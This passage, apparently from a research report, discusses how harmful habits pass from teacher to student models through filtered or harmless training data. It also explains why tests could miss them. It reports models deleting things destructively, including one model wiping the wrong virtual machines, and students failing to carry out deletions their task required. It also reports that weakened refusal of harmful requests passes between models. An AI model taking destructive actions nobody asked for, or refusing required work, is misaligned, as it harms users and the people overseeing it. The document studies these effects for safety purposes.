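Having the student write its own training text doesn't do much to prevent the transfer. Askin and colleagues tried a form of distillation in which the student produces all the text and the teacher only rates how likely each token is. The student gave harmful answers 67.2% of the time, more often than students that copied the teacher's text. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that traits such as harshness can also pass through the scores a judging model gives, but less reliably. In three of twelve cases, all with Llama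 models, the trait did not pass to the student, and in two others the student moved away from the judge's trait.

Filtering did make Balaji and colleagues' simulated robots safer, but their demonstrations came from people. People share no weights with a robot, so if habits can pass through filtered data only between models that share weights, unsafe habits could not have reached these robots that way.

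Dang and colleagues recommend testing how both teacher and student behave on ambiguous tasks, and recording which model produced the training data. Their results also show that such a test could easily miss the habit. The table gives the single-step rates for menus with different numbers of harmless alternatives.

| Harmless alternatives | Original model | Student | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
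| 1 | 77.2% | 82.7% | 5.5 |
| 2 | 40.6% | 68.2% | 27.6 |
| 5 | 9.2% | 49.9% | 40.7 |
| 10 | 1.4% | 37.1% | 35.7 |
| Full menu | 1.2% | 35.5% | 34.3 |

With only one alternative to destruction, both models choose destruction most of the time, so the student looks almost normal. It would also look normal in a test of whether it obeys explicit prohibitions. On tasks that ruled out deletion, for example because an account was under a legal hold, students destroyed something in 0 to 3% of trials in all but one set of runs, where the rate was 14.1%. On three general tests of ability, the student of the deleting teacher scored about as well as the original model. The inherited habit appears mainly when nobody has said what to do, as was the case when GPT-5.6 Sol deleted the wrong virtual machines.

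### Whether restraint passes on

If a habit of deleting can pass from one model to another through harmless plans, a habit of not deleting might too. Developers could then easily spread that habit from one careful model to many others. None of these experiments tests this properly, though two come fairly close.

Dang and colleagues trained student models on the plans of a teacher model that preferred reversible actions. The students took the reversible action in 82.7% of trials, compared with 1.0% for the original model. But the filter removed only destructive plans, so the training data still contained reversible actions, and Dang and colleagues say the students may simply have imitated them. The preference was also too broad. The tasks in this test required deletion, for example because company policy demanded the removal of a confirmed botnet account, and the students mostly failed to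 delete.

Askin and colleagues took student models that narrow training had made harmful and trained them on a well-behaved teacher's answers to ordinary questions. The students then behaved almost as well as the original model. However, nobody had filtered the teacher's answers, which could have included explicit examples of good conduct. The students had also received extensive safety training before they were made harmful, so they may have recovered their earlier restraint rather than learned it from the teacher.

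The transfer of weakened restraint from one model to another is better documented. In *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, Konig, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) weakened two teacher models' tendency to refuse harmful requests by varying amounts, then trained student models only on harmless material. Both teachers passed on the weakness. With Llama 2, this happened only once the researchers had weakened the teacher beyond a certain point, while with Qwen2.5 the effect grew continuously as they weakened the teacher further.

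A useful prohibition also needs exceptions, but the evidence is mixed on whether a model can pass on a habit that applies only under certain conditions. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. Students trained only on number lists from this teacher answered in French on 23.5% of such prompts and never on the others. Dang and colleagues trained a teacher to delete only after a certain phrase, and its students inherited no tendency to delete, perhaps because the teacher had learned the condition poorly.

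A proper test of restraint would take a careful teacher's plans, remove every instance of archiving, asking or choosing the reversible option, and train a student on the rest. The original Llama would be a poor student for this test with the full menu of options, because it chose destruction in only 1.2% of trials and could hardly improve. With only one harmless alternative, it chose destruction in 77.2% of trials, which would leave plenty of room to detect any restraint it learned.
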